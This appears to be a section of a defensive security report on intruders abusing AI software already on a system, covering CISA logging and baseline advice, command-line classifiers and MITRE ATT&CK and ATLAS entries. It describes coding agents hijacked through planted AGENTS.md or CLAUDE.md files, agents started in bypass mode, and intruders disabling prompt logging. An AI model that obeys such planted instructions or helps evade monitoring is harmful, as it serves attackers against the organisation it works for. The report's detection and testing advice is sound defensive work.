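Government guidance described most of these difficulties before coding agents were common. *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (2024), issued by the US agency CISA with British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand partners, does not discuss AI software, but its account of ordinary LOTL attacks closely matches these difficulties. CISA's test teams, which break into networks to find weaknesses, often use these techniques, and defenders rarely detect them. The guide attributes this to security staff working apart from the IT department, EDR software not tuned to the network, and logging left at its default settings.

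Because an intruder can switch off local logging or erase the logs, CISA's first recommendation is that machines send their records at once to a separate store that authorised people can read but nobody can change. An intruder can then stop new records but can't remove the earlier ones, which cover the break-in. CISA also advises checking regularly that events still arrive, because updates can break logging without anyone noticing. A laptop that is online but has stopped sending records should trigger a separate alert.

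The second recommendation is to keep a baseline, a description of normal activity detailed enough for exceptions to stand out. For each commonly abused tool, defenders should know who uses it, with which commands and at what times. For AI software, a baseline might state that Ollama runs only on one server, that only the chat assistant connects to it, and that agents start without supervision only under the account for automated jobs. Defenders can then look for exceptions to these statements instead of every use of the software, which is how an organisation reduces its false-alarm rate from 1% towards 0.02%.

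CISA warns against overly broad exceptions to detection rules and gives the example of PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running programs on other computers. Companies often exempt PsExec because administrators use it daily, and attackers then use it to spread. Exempting every process that Claude Code starts would create the same problem.

#### Machine learning on command lines

The guide also suggests using machine learning to compare current activity with the baseline. Oesch and colleagues summarise earlier research by Boros, Ongun and others that trained programs to recognise malicious LOTL commands. The programs use features such as odd special characters, data encoded as text, variables that hide part of a command, and the order of commands, since each may look harmless alone. Ongun and colleagues addressed the shortage of labelled examples with active learning, in which the program selects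 the commands it classifies with the least confidence for an analyst to label.

These methods can still help once a model's output becomes a command. They can't detect an intruder who only uses Gemini Nano to sort documents, because that leaves hardly any command to examine. Coding agents may also have made the features these methods rely on less reliable. Sophos had to tighten an old rule for a way of formatting PowerShell text that attackers used as a disguise, because agents had begun to write PowerShell in the same style. A classifier trained on commands from before 2025 would probably also mistake agents' commands for attacks until someone retrained it on them.

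### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams label their detection rules with entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, also runs ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Both now cover some attacks that use AI models or inference software already on a system.

ATT&CK split its category for avoiding defenses into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Stealth covers hiding among normal activity, which is the purpose of living off the land. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* places stopping logging and tampering with EDR software under Defense Impairment. An intruder who disables prompt logging gives up some stealth, because defenders can notice the gap in the logs.

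According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques for company networks and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. This is presumably the breach whose operator gave Claude Code its instructions in a CLAUDE.md file.

Two entries in MITRE's ATLAS fit the attacks on coding agents, such as Nx and the planted AGENTS.md. *AI Agent* concerns agents already on the victim's system that an intruder uses for command and control, for example by changing their settings or planting text in what they read. *Local AI Agent* covers agents that operate a computer, and MITRE explains there that whoever controls such an agent gains its access. A script that sends prompts to Ollama or Gemini Nano fits neither entry well, because the model only returns text and the intruder's own program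 carries out the other steps.

The entries give defenders little help with what to record, because D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, lists no files, processes or other traces for either of them yet. The technique labels on detection rules can also mislead. Splunk labels its rule for new model files with the ATT&CK technique for creating or changing system processes, which downloading a model does not do. A chart of covered techniques would wrongly show that the rule detects malicious startup services.

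MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense found a similar problem in 144 shared detection rules for Windows. The rules' ATT&CK labels did not indicate how well the rules worked. A more reliable check is to imitate an attack and see whether an alert arrives. The centre has begun writing playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026). An organisation would have to write its own tests for the attacks covered here. A good first test would be a harmless package whose installation script starts the approved coding agent in bypass mode on an isolated machine. If nobody receives an alert, the team can check each step from the command-line record to the central store to find the one that failed.
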